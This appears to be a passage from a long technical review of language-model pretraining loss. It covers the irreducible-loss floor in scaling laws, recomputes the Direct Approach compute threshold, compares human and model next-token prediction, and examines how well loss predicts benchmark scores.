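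Schaeffer and colleagues call this a gentle rise, which is reasonable for their question of how much data to use per parameter. They also found that E barely changed across three ways of counting the actual models' parameters. But their extreme values of E would be a serious problem for anyone who needs reducible loss. If Chinchilla's total loss is 1.97, its reducible loss is 0.41 with the lowest value of E and 0.07 with the highest.

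The broadest objection came from a reader of Barnett's post, who argued that E is specific to one architecture and training regime. Barnett replied that E should still approach the true entropy if the class of models is broad enough.

Barnett's reply is about the true limit, and it is sound if infinitely large transformers can represent the text's distribution exactly. Henighan and colleagues state the same assumption. But the fitted E is extrapolated from models with at most 16 billion parameters, so it could be wrong even if larger models would eventually reach the true limit. Barnett and Besiroglu caution that the 2022 law applies only to the model and dataset used to fit it.

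### Hilberg's conjecture

Shannon thought that the entropy per character levelled off at around 100 letters of context. In 1990, Wolfgang Hilberg argued that the same data fit a continuing decline, in proportion to 1/√N for N characters of context. If that decline continued, a hundredfold increase in context would cut the entropy per character tenfold. It would approach zero as the context grew, although longer texts would still contain more information in total.

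Language models allow this to be tested on much longer passages. Scheibner and colleagues ran four open models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on tens of thousands of passages from the web. The loss per character was still falling slowly at about 10,000 characters. The decline was much slower than results for short contexts suggested, which counts against Hilberg's rate, but the entropy could still eventually fall to zero. Part of the decline came from tokens that became almost certain given enough preceding text.

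The loss on poetry did seem to level off, but this could be a limit of the model instead of a property of poems. Scheibner and colleagues say they can't tell whether differences between genres come from the texts or from the models' training data. Three of the four models had almost identical losses at long contexts, which could mean that all three were close to the true distribution or that they shared the same weaknesses.

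Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, start from a version of Hilberg's hypothesis that allows for a floor above zero:

H_n − H_∞ ∝ n^−γ

Here H_n is the entropy of the next token given the n tokens before it, and H_∞ is the entropy rate. The estimated exponent γ is 0.325 for a set of simple machine-written stories and 0.265 for Wikipedia articles. At these values, halving the remaining gap to H_∞ takes about 8 times as much context for the stories and 14 times as much for Wikipedia. Cutting it tenfold takes about 1,200 and 6,000 times as much, respectively.

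In their theory, a model can use a distant token only if it has trained on enough data to detect the faint correlation across that distance. The usable context therefore grows as a power of the amount of training data, and the loss falls as the context grows. They used only the statistics of the text to predict how quickly the loss falls, and small models trained from scratch closely matched the prediction. They estimated γ by fitting a plain power law to the loss at short contexts, without subtracting any floor. The experiments are thus compatible with a very low H_∞ but do little to constrain its value.

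If Hilberg was right, nearly all of a model's loss is reducible in principle, but only with unlimited context and the data to learn from it. With a fixed context window, the loss would still level off at a floor set by that window. The Direct Approach has a similar limit, because a judge who reads a 10,000-token paper can use only the evidence inside the paper. The relevant floor is therefore the average of H_n over the first 10,000 tokens, which could be well above zero even if H_∞ is not. Forecasters need an estimate of this floor for scientific papers, but nobody has made one. Chinchilla's E is a different quantity, because it applies to a different window and different text.

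### What looks random depends on the predictor

Entropy assumes a predictor with unlimited time to compute. Suppose a text contains a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes, followed by one of those primes. The prime adds at most one bit of information in Shannon's sense, because it must be one of the number's two prime factors. A predictor that can't factor the number has to treat the prime as nearly random, and incurs a loss of about 1,000 bits on it.

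Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, build a theory around this difference. They split the information in a dataset into time-bounded entropy, which looks random to a predictor with a given amount of compute, and epiplexity, the structure that such a predictor can learn. For example, a pseudorandom number generator turns a short secret key into a long string of digits. The string's true entropy is at most that of the key, but its time-bounded entropy is close to the maximum for its length. Their examples of data with little to learn include configuration files full of random access keys and hashes.

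Real models therefore have a floor that is above the true entropy and depends on how much they can compute. With more compute, models can learn structure that previously looked like noise, so a loss that is irreducible for one generation of models may not be for the next. A scaling law with a single constant E can't represent this. The dependence on compute also means that two datasets with the same reducible loss can offer very different amounts to learn. Finzi and colleagues report cases in which presenting the same data in a different order raised the training loss but led the model to learn more structure and perform better on unfamiliar tasks.

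### Rerunning the 10,000-token threshold

The Direct Approach sets a target reducible loss of 0.0088 nats per token for a 10,000-token paper, with 90% confidence and a slowdown of 50. Reaching this target takes about 1.3 × 10^33 FLOP under the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues printed.

Besiroglu and colleagues found two faults behind those constants. The original fitting program stopped too early, because it averaged the errors over training runs instead of adding them up, and the printed values were too heavily rounded. Their own fit, to 240 recovered runs, is

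L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

For the lowest loss at a given compute, the size penalty should now make up 51% of the reducible loss. The calculation is otherwise the same as before:

- size: 482.01/N^0.3478 = 0.00451, so N ≈ 2.9 × 10^14 parameters
- data: 2085.43/D^0.3658 = 0.00428, so D ≈ 3.5 × 10^15 tokens
- compute: 6ND ≈ 6 × 10^30 FLOP

The requirement falls by a factor of about 200. Changing the constants a few at a time shows where the fall comes from.

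| Constants | Compute needed (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 2022 values as printed | 1.3 × 10^33 |
| 2022 values before rounding | 7 × 10^32 |
| The same, with the new β | 1 × 10^29 |
| The same, with the new β and B | 9 × 10^30 |
| All constants refitted | 6 × 10^30 |

The difference comes mainly from the data exponent β. Raising it from 0.285 to 0.366 makes the data penalty shrink much faster as data grows, and the larger B offsets only part of this. Compared with the unrounded 2022 values, the amount of data needed falls by a factor of about 60, while the number of parameters needed falls only by half.

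E doesn't appear in this calculation because the target is already expressed as reducible loss, but it still affects the result because all five constants are fitted together. At 100 billion training tokens, the data penalty is 0.30 nats under the unrounded 2022 constants and 0.20 under the new ones. The new E is 0.12 nats higher, which roughly cancels the difference. Both fits have to match the same losses, so a higher E comes with a steeper curve.

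Two invented curves illustrate how large this effect can be, each giving the loss of the best model for a given amount of compute. The first has an irreducible loss of 1.69 and closely follows the published Chinchilla formula. Its reducible loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.154. The second has an irreducible loss of 1.50 and an exponent of −0.122.

| | Floor 1.69 | Floor 1.50 |
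|---|---|---|
| Loss at 10^19 FLOP | 2.98 | 2.98 |
| Loss at 10^20 FLOP | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Loss at 10^21 FLOP | 2.32 | 2.34 |
| Loss at 10^22 FLOP | 2.14 | 2.14 |
| Compute for a reducible loss of 0.0088 | about 10^33 FLOP | about 10^37 FLOP |

The threshold moves by four orders of magnitude, although the curves are never much more than 0.02 nats apart across a thousandfold range of compute. Besiroglu and colleagues could read losses from the original plot only to within about 0.01 nats. A real fit uses hundreds of runs and can separate the curves better than that reading error suggests, but only if the assumed formula is exactly right.

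### Reducible and total loss

Models can be compared and ranked by total loss without knowing the irreducible loss. If two models have losses of 1.97 and 1.90 nats on the same text with the same tokenizer, the irreducible loss cancels in the subtraction, and the second model's KL divergence from the text distribution is exactly 0.07 nats lower.

The proportional difference between two models' reducible losses depends on the assumed floor. With a floor of 1.82, the better model's reducible loss is 47% lower than the other's. With a floor of 1.69 it is 25% lower, and with a floor of zero it is less than 4% lower. The amount of text that a judge needs depends on the same ratio, so it almost doubles with a floor of 1.82 and hardly changes with a floor of zero. Anyone who says that a model is halfway to perfect prediction, or will be in a given year, has assumed a value for the floor. Pachocki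 concedes that the floor of OpenAI's measure is unknown, so the chart supports only statements about total loss.

Forecasters can't assume that little is left to learn when total loss flattens. Henighan and colleagues adapted their image models to recognise objects, and recognition kept improving with model size even where the pretraining loss had almost stopped falling. They concluded that the last few bits may contain much of the meaning.

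The uncertainty in E matters most when a model's loss is close to E, as it would be at the Direct Approach's target. Besiroglu and colleagues give E a standard error of 0.03 nats, which covers sampling error but not the possibility that the formula is wrong. The target is a reducible loss of 0.0088 nats, less than a third of that standard error. A model that met the target would have a total loss of about 1.826. Subtracting an E of 1.817 ± 0.03 from that could not show whether the model had succeeded, so its developer would have to give its papers to the judges to find out.

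## What would human-level loss mean if people predict text worse than models do?

The simplest way to choose a target loss would be to measure how well people predict text. But models matched people at this by about 2019, when they still wrote much worse than people. This doesn't show that human-level loss means nothing, or that models are already superhuman at the skill that matters.

### Two guessing games

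Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, mostly at the AI safety lab Redwood Research, ran two experiments for *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*. In the first, 60 people read random extracts from a collection of web pages one token at a time, guessing the most likely next token before seeing the correct one. The participants were lab staff, advisers and members of a Facebook group, and the lab paid them $30 an hour.

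People were right on 29% of 18,530 guesses. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, was right 56% of the time on the same text. Even GPT-Neo-125M, with less than a thousandth of GPT-3's parameters, beat every participant.

Accuracy isn't enough to calculate a loss, which requires probabilities. Nobody can write out a probability for each of 50,000 tokens, so the 54 players in the second game gave the odds between just two. They saw a passage of up to 120 tokens and two candidates for the next token. One was the true token, and the other came from GPT-2 Small, a model with 117 million parameters. They chose one of 11 confidence levels, from 1% to 99%.

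Such odds are enough to recover a probability, because the probabilities of all tokens add up to 1:

h(y) = 1 / Σ h(x)/h(y)

Here h(y) is the player's probability for the true token y, and the sum runs over every possible token x, including y. Suppose only three words could follow "I really like", and a player thinks "chocolate" is twice as likely as "music" and four times as likely as "dogs". The ratios of each word's probability to that of "chocolate" are 1, 0.5 and 0.25, which add up to 1.75, so the player's probability for "chocolate" is 1/1.75, or about 0.57.

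With a real vocabulary, this would take about 50,000 questions per position. The team instead asked about roughly ten tokens sampled from GPT-2 Small, and divided each ratio by the probability GPT-2 Small gave that token. They also pooled answers from different people, assuming that everyone assigns the same probabilities. On 1,640 comparisons, people did worse than GPT-2 Small.

### How far to trust the scores

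The players didn't know how the tokenizer splits words. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap in accuracy narrowed considerably. The tokenizer may not explain all of the narrowing, because the filter also removed many rare names, which models are unusually good at predicting.

In *Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text*, Vaidya, Turek and Huth (2023) asked 100 people to predict whole words in transcripts of spoken stories. On a first reading, people were about as accurate as a version of GPT-2 Small adapted to such stories and to predicting whole words. How people rank against the smallest models therefore depends on the text and on whether they predict words or tokens. But GPT-3's lead in the Redwood game is so large that tokenization alone probably doesn't explain it.

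The players also had little practice. Even the seven who made over 500 guesses each spent only about five hours on the task, whereas Go professionals train for years. Those seven scored between 26% and 32%. The Redwood team thought some people might beat GPT-2 Small or GPT-Neo-1.3B with practice, but even the best would very probably lose to much larger models. Players also had no chance to study a subject before predicting text about it, so the scores are weak evidence about how well a chemist would predict chemistry papers.

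The perplexity estimate is less reliable than the accuracy scores because players can't give odds lower than 1 to 99. If one of ten sampled tokens is absurd and GPT-2 Small gave it a probability of 1 in 10,000, dividing the player's lowest possible odds by that probability gives a term of about 100. The average of the ten terms is then at least 10, so the player's estimated probability for the true token can't exceed 0.1. To make the comparison fairer, the team rounded the models' answers to the same 11 levels. Coarser rounding hurt the models much more than the people, which suggests that people weren't giving finely graded probabilities.

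With so few sampled tokens, the method also tends to err in the opposite direction, underestimating loss by up to half a bit in tests on models. The experiment supports the claim that human perplexity is high, but it can't provide a number to use as a target.

### Where a human perplexity of 12 came from

Forecasters already had an estimate of human perplexity. A 2020 presentation by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro listed a perplexity of 12 per word for people and 20.5 for GPT-3, which would mean that people predict text much better than GPT-3. The figure of 12 came from *Estimation of Gap Between Current Language Models and Human Performance* (Shen, Oualil and colleagues, 2017), which warned that it is difficult to give a perplexity for humans.

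Shen's team estimated the human value from ratings of sentences, not from people's predictions. According to Shlegeris and colleagues, raters scored sentences from 0 (clearly inhuman) to 3 (clearly human), and each model's score was the number of 3s divided by the number of 0s. The team fitted a cubic curve to the models' scores and perplexities, then extended it to a human score. The best model on the curve was a small neural network of an older type, so the human value lay far outside the data. The 12 and the 20.5 also come from different collections of text, though this probably matters less.

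In *Forecasting progress in language models*, Barnett cited the 12 as broadly consistent with his main target, Shannon's lower figure of 0.6 bits per character. The conversions below use his average of 5.6 characters per word.

| | Perplexity per word | Bits per character |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon's lower figure | 10 | 0.6 |
| Shen and colleagues' human value | 12 | 0.64 |
| GPT-3 on Penn Treebank, a standard test set | 20.5 | 0.78 |
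| Shannon's upper figure | 155 | 1.3 |

GPT-3's loss was therefore far below the upper figure, which reflects how well Shannon's guesser did. Barnett wasn't surprised, because understanding English well doesn't make someone good at guessing the next character. The lower figure is for an ideal predictor, not a person. A participant in the 2020 online discussion *Where is human level on text prediction* estimated GPT-3's loss on a different body of text at 0.62 bits per character, just above the lower figure, even though GPT-3 was plainly not at human level in general.

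Participants in the same discussion considered what would follow if GPT-3 already predicted text better than people. One had feared that matching people at this task would require general human-level intelligence. If GPT-3 had done it without such intelligence, the fear was wrong, and human-level AI was probably further off. Another said more broadly that a model could make up for poor common sense by memorizing quotations and stock phrases, so low loss would not guarantee the abilities people care about.

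The Redwood experiments support the claim that models had overtaken people at predicting text. They don't rule out that lower loss would later bring human-level reasoning. People have a high loss partly because they haven't memorized much of the web, which has little to do with how well they reason. So there was never a good reason to expect a model to reason as well as a person once its loss matched a person's.

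### Predicting and producing

A mathematician can write a good proof without being able to predict how another mathematician would word it. If authors begin a certain proof with "Let", "Suppose", "Assume" or "Consider" equally often, the lowest possible average loss on the first word is ln 4, or 1.39 nats. A mathematician who always writes "Suppose", and expects others to do the same, might give it a probability of 97% and the other three 1% each. The mathematician's average loss would then be 3.46 nats, even if every proof they wrote was correct.

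Shlegeris and colleagues explain the difference similarly. A writer needs to find only one of the plausible continuations that a predictor has to cover. A language model must also devote some of its capacity to features of text that don't affect coherence.

Predicting text well doesn't guarantee writing it well. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) points out that a model could beat people at predicting tokens and still be poor at planning, and that its advantage might come from storing more general knowledge. GPT-2 matched or beat people at prediction but wrote less coherent text than they did. This is strong evidence against the idea that models were already superhuman at what matters, but it does support the narrower claim that even modest models contain a great deal of information about text that a typical reader lacks.

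The other conclusion, that human-level loss is meaningless, is correct if "human-level loss" means the loss a person would achieve as a predictor. But Barnett and Besiroglu base their threshold on judging long outputs. In a discussion of the Redwood results, Barnett defended this choice with the example of a robot that learns tennis by imitating players. Most people would call the robot human-level when it played as well as a person, not when it could predict an expert's next muscle movement.

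This reply answers the objection that models passed the threshold years ago, since a judge could easily identify GPT-2 from a long text. However, the resulting target is not a loss that people achieve, and the two can be far apart. Suppose a million authors are equally likely to have written a given text. The probability of any text under the whole population is at least a millionth of its probability under any one author. A judge reading that author's work can therefore gain at most ln(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats, of evidence for that author over the population, however long the text is. With a slowdown of 50, a human judge would gain less than 0.3 nats, while 90% confidence requires 2.20.

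The author would thus pass as a typical human writer, but would predict the other 999,999 badly. If people predict no better than GPT-2 Small, the size penalty in the Chinchilla formula alone puts their reducible loss at about 0.7 nats per token. This figure is very rough, but it is about 80 times the target of 0.0088 for a 10,000-token paper. To meet the target, a model must be able to imitate the whole population of authors, while writing one good paper requires only the ability of one of them. This is another reason to treat the resulting compute estimate as an upper bound.

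A critic in the same discussion also objected to using human text as the standard of quality. If the best possible output is whatever people write, people are perfect by definition and no model can surpass them. A threshold based on this standard could show when a model equals people, but not when it writes better papers than they do.

### Lower loss and human readers

Lower loss means a closer match to the text that people write, but not always to what readers expect. Psychologists study those expectations by measuring reading times, because people slow down at words they find hard to predict. A word's surprisal is its negative log-probability under a model, so average surprisal is the model's loss. *The Depth of a Prediction* (2026) reviews research in which surprisal predicts reading times in eleven languages.

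Early studies found that models with lower loss fitted reading times better, but the relationship reverses among larger models. In *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, Oh and Schuler (2022) tested 17 models from three families on reading times from 181 people who read stories and 10 who read newspaper editorials. In every family, the fit got worse with each increase in size. The larger models gave nouns, adjectives and names too little surprisal to account for how long people spent on them.

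In *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, Oh and Schuler (2023) looked for the turning point in eight models trained on the same 300 billion tokens in the same order. Most models predicted human reading times best after about 2 billion tokens, then got worse. Models of different sizes lay on one continuous curve relating loss to fit, so the turning point depended more on loss than on size. This modestly supports the threshold claim, although all the models shared the same training data and basic design.

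*To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) attributes the reversal to memory. An English-speaking child has experienced at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while Meta's Llama 3 trained on up to 15 trillion tokens. Such a model can predict "Tupelo" as Elvis Presley's birthplace with high probability, a fact many readers never knew or have forgotten. Models also remember the text they have just read much better than people do. When Vaidya's team repeated a passage, GPT-2 predicted its words almost perfectly, while people improved only modestly. For one passage, the correlation between GPT-2's scores and people's fell from 0.87 on the first reading to 0.05 on the third.

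Oh and Linzen call the evidence for their explanation preliminary. *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025) complicates that explanation, because it found that models with a more human-like memory learned language better but predicted reading times less accurately.

Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, propose that reading times mostly reflect simple statistics, such as how common a word is and how often it follows the previous word. The eyes usually leave a word within a quarter of a second, probably before the reader has fully processed the context. If so, the reversal mainly reflects eye movements and gives little reason to think better models understand text in a less human way. But *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly*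 (2025) reports the same pattern in brain scans, so eye movements may not fully explain it.

The trend reverses when people have time to think of a word. Jacobs and Grobol (2026), in *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, compared models' predictions with people's on 3,085 unfinished sentences, for each of which at least 100 people had suggested the next word. Larger models generally matched the suggestions better, though still not well. When three-quarters of people gave the same word, the best model gave it a probability of only about a quarter. So as a model's loss falls, its next-word predictions can become more like people's even as it gets worse at predicting where readers slow down.

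## How well does pretraining loss predict scores on tasks?

Loss closely predicts average test scores among models trained on the same data, and two such models with equal loss usually score about the same. When the training data differs, lower loss still tends to go with higher scores, but models with equal loss can score differently. Loss is much less useful for predicting when a model will start to succeed at a particular task.

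### What averaging hides

Loss is an average over all tokens, so a skill that matters for few of them barely affects it. Suppose a skill matters for one token in a million, and learning it raises the probability of the right token there from 0.6% to 90%. Loss on that token falls by 5 nats, but average loss falls by only 0.000005 nats. If commas make up 4% of all tokens, reducing the loss on them by 0.1 nats lowers the average by 0.004 nats, as much as learning 800 such skills.

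A single mistake in a long text is diluted in the same way. If it adds 5 nats to the total loss, it raises the average over 10,000 tokens by only 0.0005 nats. Transformers are the standard design for language models, and *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves a general version of this for one class of them. If such a model can correctly copy a string of 0s and 1s however long it gets, there are long strings that it copies wrongly with almost the same perplexity.

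Gwern Branwen used similar arithmetic in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay about GPT-3, to argue that the last small gains in loss are the most valuable. Learning letter frequencies, words and punctuation cuts a model's loss from 8 bits per character to 3 or 4, but later gains are much smaller. In a 73-character sentence about Janelle liking ice cream, a model that picks "he" or "she" at random loses one bit on the pronoun, which averages 0.014 bits per character over the sentence. Branwen estimates that errors such as describing a living character as dead ten sentences later add less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character.

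Once a model has learned spelling, grammar and common phrases, correcting its remaining errors increasingly requires it to understand causes, logic and people's intentions. Branwen concluded that a model with a low enough loss would have to understand what it was predicting. Branwen also assumed that people achieve a loss of about 0.7 bits per character. The Redwood guessing experiments make that figure doubtful, but the argument doesn't depend on it.

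The argument is sound for a perfect predictor, but it doesn't show what an imperfect one has learned. A model whose loss falls by 0.001 bits may have become better at reasoning or memorized more names. Branwen also suggested that a model might keep absorbing facts without ever learning to reason, though GPT-3 seemed to have largely settled the matter. Branwen answered "I don't know" to the question of which abilities a further 30% fall in loss would bring, and nobody else seemed to know either.

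### Many small skills, one smooth curve

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed an explanation of how a smooth fall in loss could consist of many separate gains. They suppose that a network's knowledge comes in indivisible units, such as a fact or a procedure, which they call quanta. A network has either learned a quantum or not, and it learns the most often needed ones first. The probability that a random token needs the k-th quantum follows a power law:

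p_k ∝ k^−(α+1)

Suppose also that each quantum lowers the loss by the same amount on the tokens that need it. The reducible loss of a network that has learned the first n quanta is then proportional to the combined frequency of all the others, which is roughly

n^−α

The average therefore falls along a smooth curve even though the network learns every quantum abruptly.

The number of new skills behind a given fall in loss depends heavily on α. If each quantum takes up the same number of parameters, α equals the exponent for model size in the scaling law. That exponent is 0.34 in the Chinchilla formula, so halving the reducible loss would take about 8 times as many quanta. Michaud and colleagues fitted a plain power law to the losses of six open models from the Pythia family and got an exponent of 0.083. At that value, halving the loss would take about 4,000 times as many quanta.

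The first test of the idea used an artificial task of 500 puzzles. In each puzzle, a small network saw 100 bits and had to say whether the sum of three particular bits was odd or even. Some puzzles came up much more often than others. The networks learned each puzzle suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss followed a smooth power law.

Real language models only partly fit the theory. Michaud and colleagues recorded the loss of Pythia models on each of about 10 million tokens. On some tokens the loss dropped sharply at one model size, as the theory predicts, but on most it fell at several sizes. They suggest that most predictions draw on many quanta at once. That may be true, but it makes the theory harder to test. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a similar power law for the frequency of subtasks, but its theory suggests that networks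 learn them gradually and in parallel.

The theory also predicts how fast loss should fall with more data. If a network needs to see a quantum some minimum number of times to learn it, the exponent for data should be α/(α+1). With Chinchilla's α of 0.34, this gives 0.25, close to the published value of 0.28. With Besiroglu and colleagues' refitted constants, the prediction is 0.26, below the fitted value of 0.37. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) likewise reports that the theory usually underestimates the exponent for training steps.

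If the quantization model is even roughly right, models trained on the same data should have the same skills at the same loss, but models trained on different data may not. This is because the training data determine how often each skill is useful, and therefore the order in which networks learn the skills.

### Equal loss on the same data

*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho et al., 2026) calls the first part of this prediction the perplexity-capability correspondence. The correspondence is that models with the same pretraining data and the same perplexity have the same capabilities, including ones that would have been hard to name in advance. This is the threshold claim without the forecast claim. The paper, which is about getting reliable results from small models, assumes the correspondence and cites an earlier experiment to support it.

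That experiment comes from Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*. They used over 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. For each one, they measured the loss on ordinary text and the loss on the correct answers to common-sense and exam questions. The two losses followed a curve of the form

L_test ≈ K (L_text − E_text)^κ + E_test

where the two E terms are the floors for each kind of text, given the training data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues then changed one part of the training at a time to see whether the curve moved. New training data moved it substantially, and even removing duplicates from one dataset moved it slightly. A different tokenizer or architecture usually made only a small difference, and model size, context length and optimizer settings made almost none.

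This result is limited because the curve describes loss on the correct answers instead of test scores. Some of the models never beat chance on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, even though the curve described their losses equally well.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared pretraining loss with task scores in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of the same English and Chinese text, and ran 12 tests on checkpoints saved during training. At a given loss, the three models' scores were indistinguishable. On the trivia test TriviaQA, the rank correlation between loss and score was −0.996, where −1 would mean that lower loss always went with a higher score. Another 28 models, with 0.3 to 6 billion parameters, mostly showed the same relationship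 between loss and score. A small model that trains for a long time can therefore score as well as a larger one that trains briefly, if both reach the same loss.

Four of the tests showed a threshold: MMLU (exam questions with four options each), a similar Chinese test, and school maths problems in English and Chinese. All three large models scored at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. The 28 smaller models stayed close to chance on all four. This is strong evidence that an ability can begin to appear at a particular loss, but the value of 2.2 applies only to the text and tokenizer used.

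Pretraining loss can still predict task scores when the training data changes slightly. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compares several ways of stretching a limited supply of training text. Runs of every size and method fell on one curve relating loss to average accuracy on five language tests. Small models score close to chance on harder tests such as GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, so for those tests the paper used loss on the correct answers instead of accuracy.

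Still, two models can have the same loss but represent language differently internally. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, using artificial text simple enough to calculate the lowest possible loss on it. Their models learned to fill in missing tokens and got very close to that minimum. Liu and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to identify parts of a sentence's structure from each model's internal representations.

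| Model | Loss | Accuracy, task A | Accuracy, task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training designed to harm transfer | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table of the true probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The lookup table has a reducible loss of zero but did worst on both tasks. Larger models also beat smaller ones with almost the same loss by 2 to 7 percentage points, depending on the dataset. Liu and colleagues link these differences to flatness, which is how little the loss rises when the parameters change slightly. Ordinary training tends to find flatter solutions, which transfer better to new tasks.

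This objection is weak against the threshold claim for existing models. One of the two bad models was deliberately trained to be bad, and ordinary training would not produce the other. Du's results suggest that ordinary training on the same data leads to similar abilities at the same loss, so the threshold claim holds well within a family of models. The objection is stronger against the Direct Approach, whose target is a reducible loss of 0.0088 nats. That close to the irreducible loss, different models would have nearly equal losses, and differences in ability might come mostly from something other than loss.

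### How a smooth loss becomes a sudden score

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. By this definition, one can't predict the ability just by extrapolating from the smaller models. A scoring rule can make an ability seem to appear suddenly even when the underlying progress is steady.

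Suppose a question has only one acceptable answer, which is 50 tokens long. If a model's average loss on those tokens is ℓ, the probability that it produces the whole answer is e^(−50ℓ).

| Loss per answer token (nats) | Typical probability of each token | Probability of the full answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 85.2% | 0.03% |
| 0.08 | 92.3% | 1.8% |
| 0.04 | 96.1% | 13.5% |
| 0.02 | 98.0% | 36.8% |
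| 0.01 | 99.0% | 60.7% |
| 0.005 | 99.5% | 77.9% |

The loss halves with each row, but the score stays near zero for two rows and then climbs quickly. With one-token answers, the score would rise only from about 85% to 99.5% over the same range. The climb would also be undetectable in pretraining loss. If tokens like these make up one in a million of the text, the average loss falls by less than 0.0000002 nats from the first row to the last.

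Scores on multiple-choice tests are irregular for a different reason, which *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) explains. A model passes a question if it gives the correct option a higher probability than each wrong one. Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 0.02 and the most likely wrong option 0.01, so it passes. A larger model gives them 0.04 and 0.05, so it fails. The loss on the correct answer has fallen from 3.91 to 3.22 nats, but the score has dropped from 1 to 0. Predicting the score therefore also requires predicting the probabilities of the specific wrong options.

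Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on five model families and twelve benchmarks. For about 90% of the ARC-Challenge questions, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute. That fell to about 40% of the questions when they instead used the correct answer's share of the probability among the listed options. Scoring each answer as right or wrong weakened the relationship further.

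These two effects may not explain every threshold. An MMLU answer can be a single letter, so the need for many correct tokens in a row doesn't apply. Du and colleagues also replaced accuracy with the probability of the correct option, which changes gradually, and the models still began to improve only below a certain loss. Some of the jump at 2.2 may therefore have been the start of a new skill. Whatever the cause, different models' scores jumped at the same loss, which supports the threshold claim. It doesn't support the forecast claim, because the jump couldn't have been predicted from the scores at losses above 2.2.

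### Predicting a score in advance

Average scores are easier to predict than scores on single tasks. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, related the two quantities with the formula

error = ε − k·e^(−γL)

where L is the loss, and ε is the error rate that models approach when their loss is very high. They fitted the curve to small models and used it to predict the average error of two larger ones, with experiments that took a twentieth of the compute. Averaging over many tasks helps because a jump on one can offset a plateau on another.

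In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined the same data for each of 46 tasks. Scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them (39%). On the other 28, scores were noisy, jumped suddenly, showed no trend, rose and fell, or got steadily worse. The jumps mainly weaken the forecast claim. The tasks on which scores fell as loss fell also contradict the ranking claim, at least for those tasks.

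The 39% figure depends partly on method, because small differences can change how scores vary with loss. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a set of common-sense questions, rose and fell in Gadre's experiments but improved steadily in another team's, which gave the models more answer options and differed in other details. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the other team saw no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses.

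More recently, researchers have looked for better predictors than average loss. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) fitted S-shaped curves from loss to score on 66 tasks. The predictions were off by 3.56 percentage points on average, even though the team supplied the true loss at each later stage. The team also trained a neural network to predict scores, using the probabilities a model gave to 256,000 individual tokens and the model's scores from the first fifth of training. The network's predictions were off by 1.99 points on average.

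Much of the information useful for predicting task scores seems to be in which tokens a model predicts well, and averaging removes it. One simpler version of the network used only the earlier scores, and another also used the average probability of the true tokens, which is closely related to loss. The version without the average made smaller errors on eight of ten groups of tasks, but adding the individual token probabilities improved the predictions for all ten.

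*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) also found that average loss is a poor predictor of accuracy much later in training. It used the first 80,000 training steps to predict accuracy after 1.4 million. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error was 0.059 using loss and 0.055 using only the amount of training, so loss predicted accuracy no better than training length did. Measures tailored to each task cut the error to 0.024. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) still predicts benchmark scores from loss, but it needs over 200 separate validation texts to fit them accurately.

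### Ranking models by loss

Within a family of models, lower loss usually means higher average scores, but small differences in loss don't reliably predict which model scores higher. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compares eight versions of a model with 150 million parameters. Every altered version beat the baseline's average accuracy of 41.0%, but the version with the lowest loss came second in accuracy. A difference of 0.05 in loss corresponded to one or two percentage points of accuracy, which is within the noise of such tests.

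*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports clearer exceptions. The models in each of its five groups differ only in weight decay, a training setting that keeps parameters small. After fine-tuning on reasoning tasks, models with lower pretraining loss tended to do better, but in three of the groups a model with lower loss sometimes did worse. In Hu and colleagues' tests, the curves based on average loss correctly ranked the final performance of competing models only about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The ranking claim therefore holds within a family for large differences in loss and for averages over many tasks, but not for close competitors or every task.

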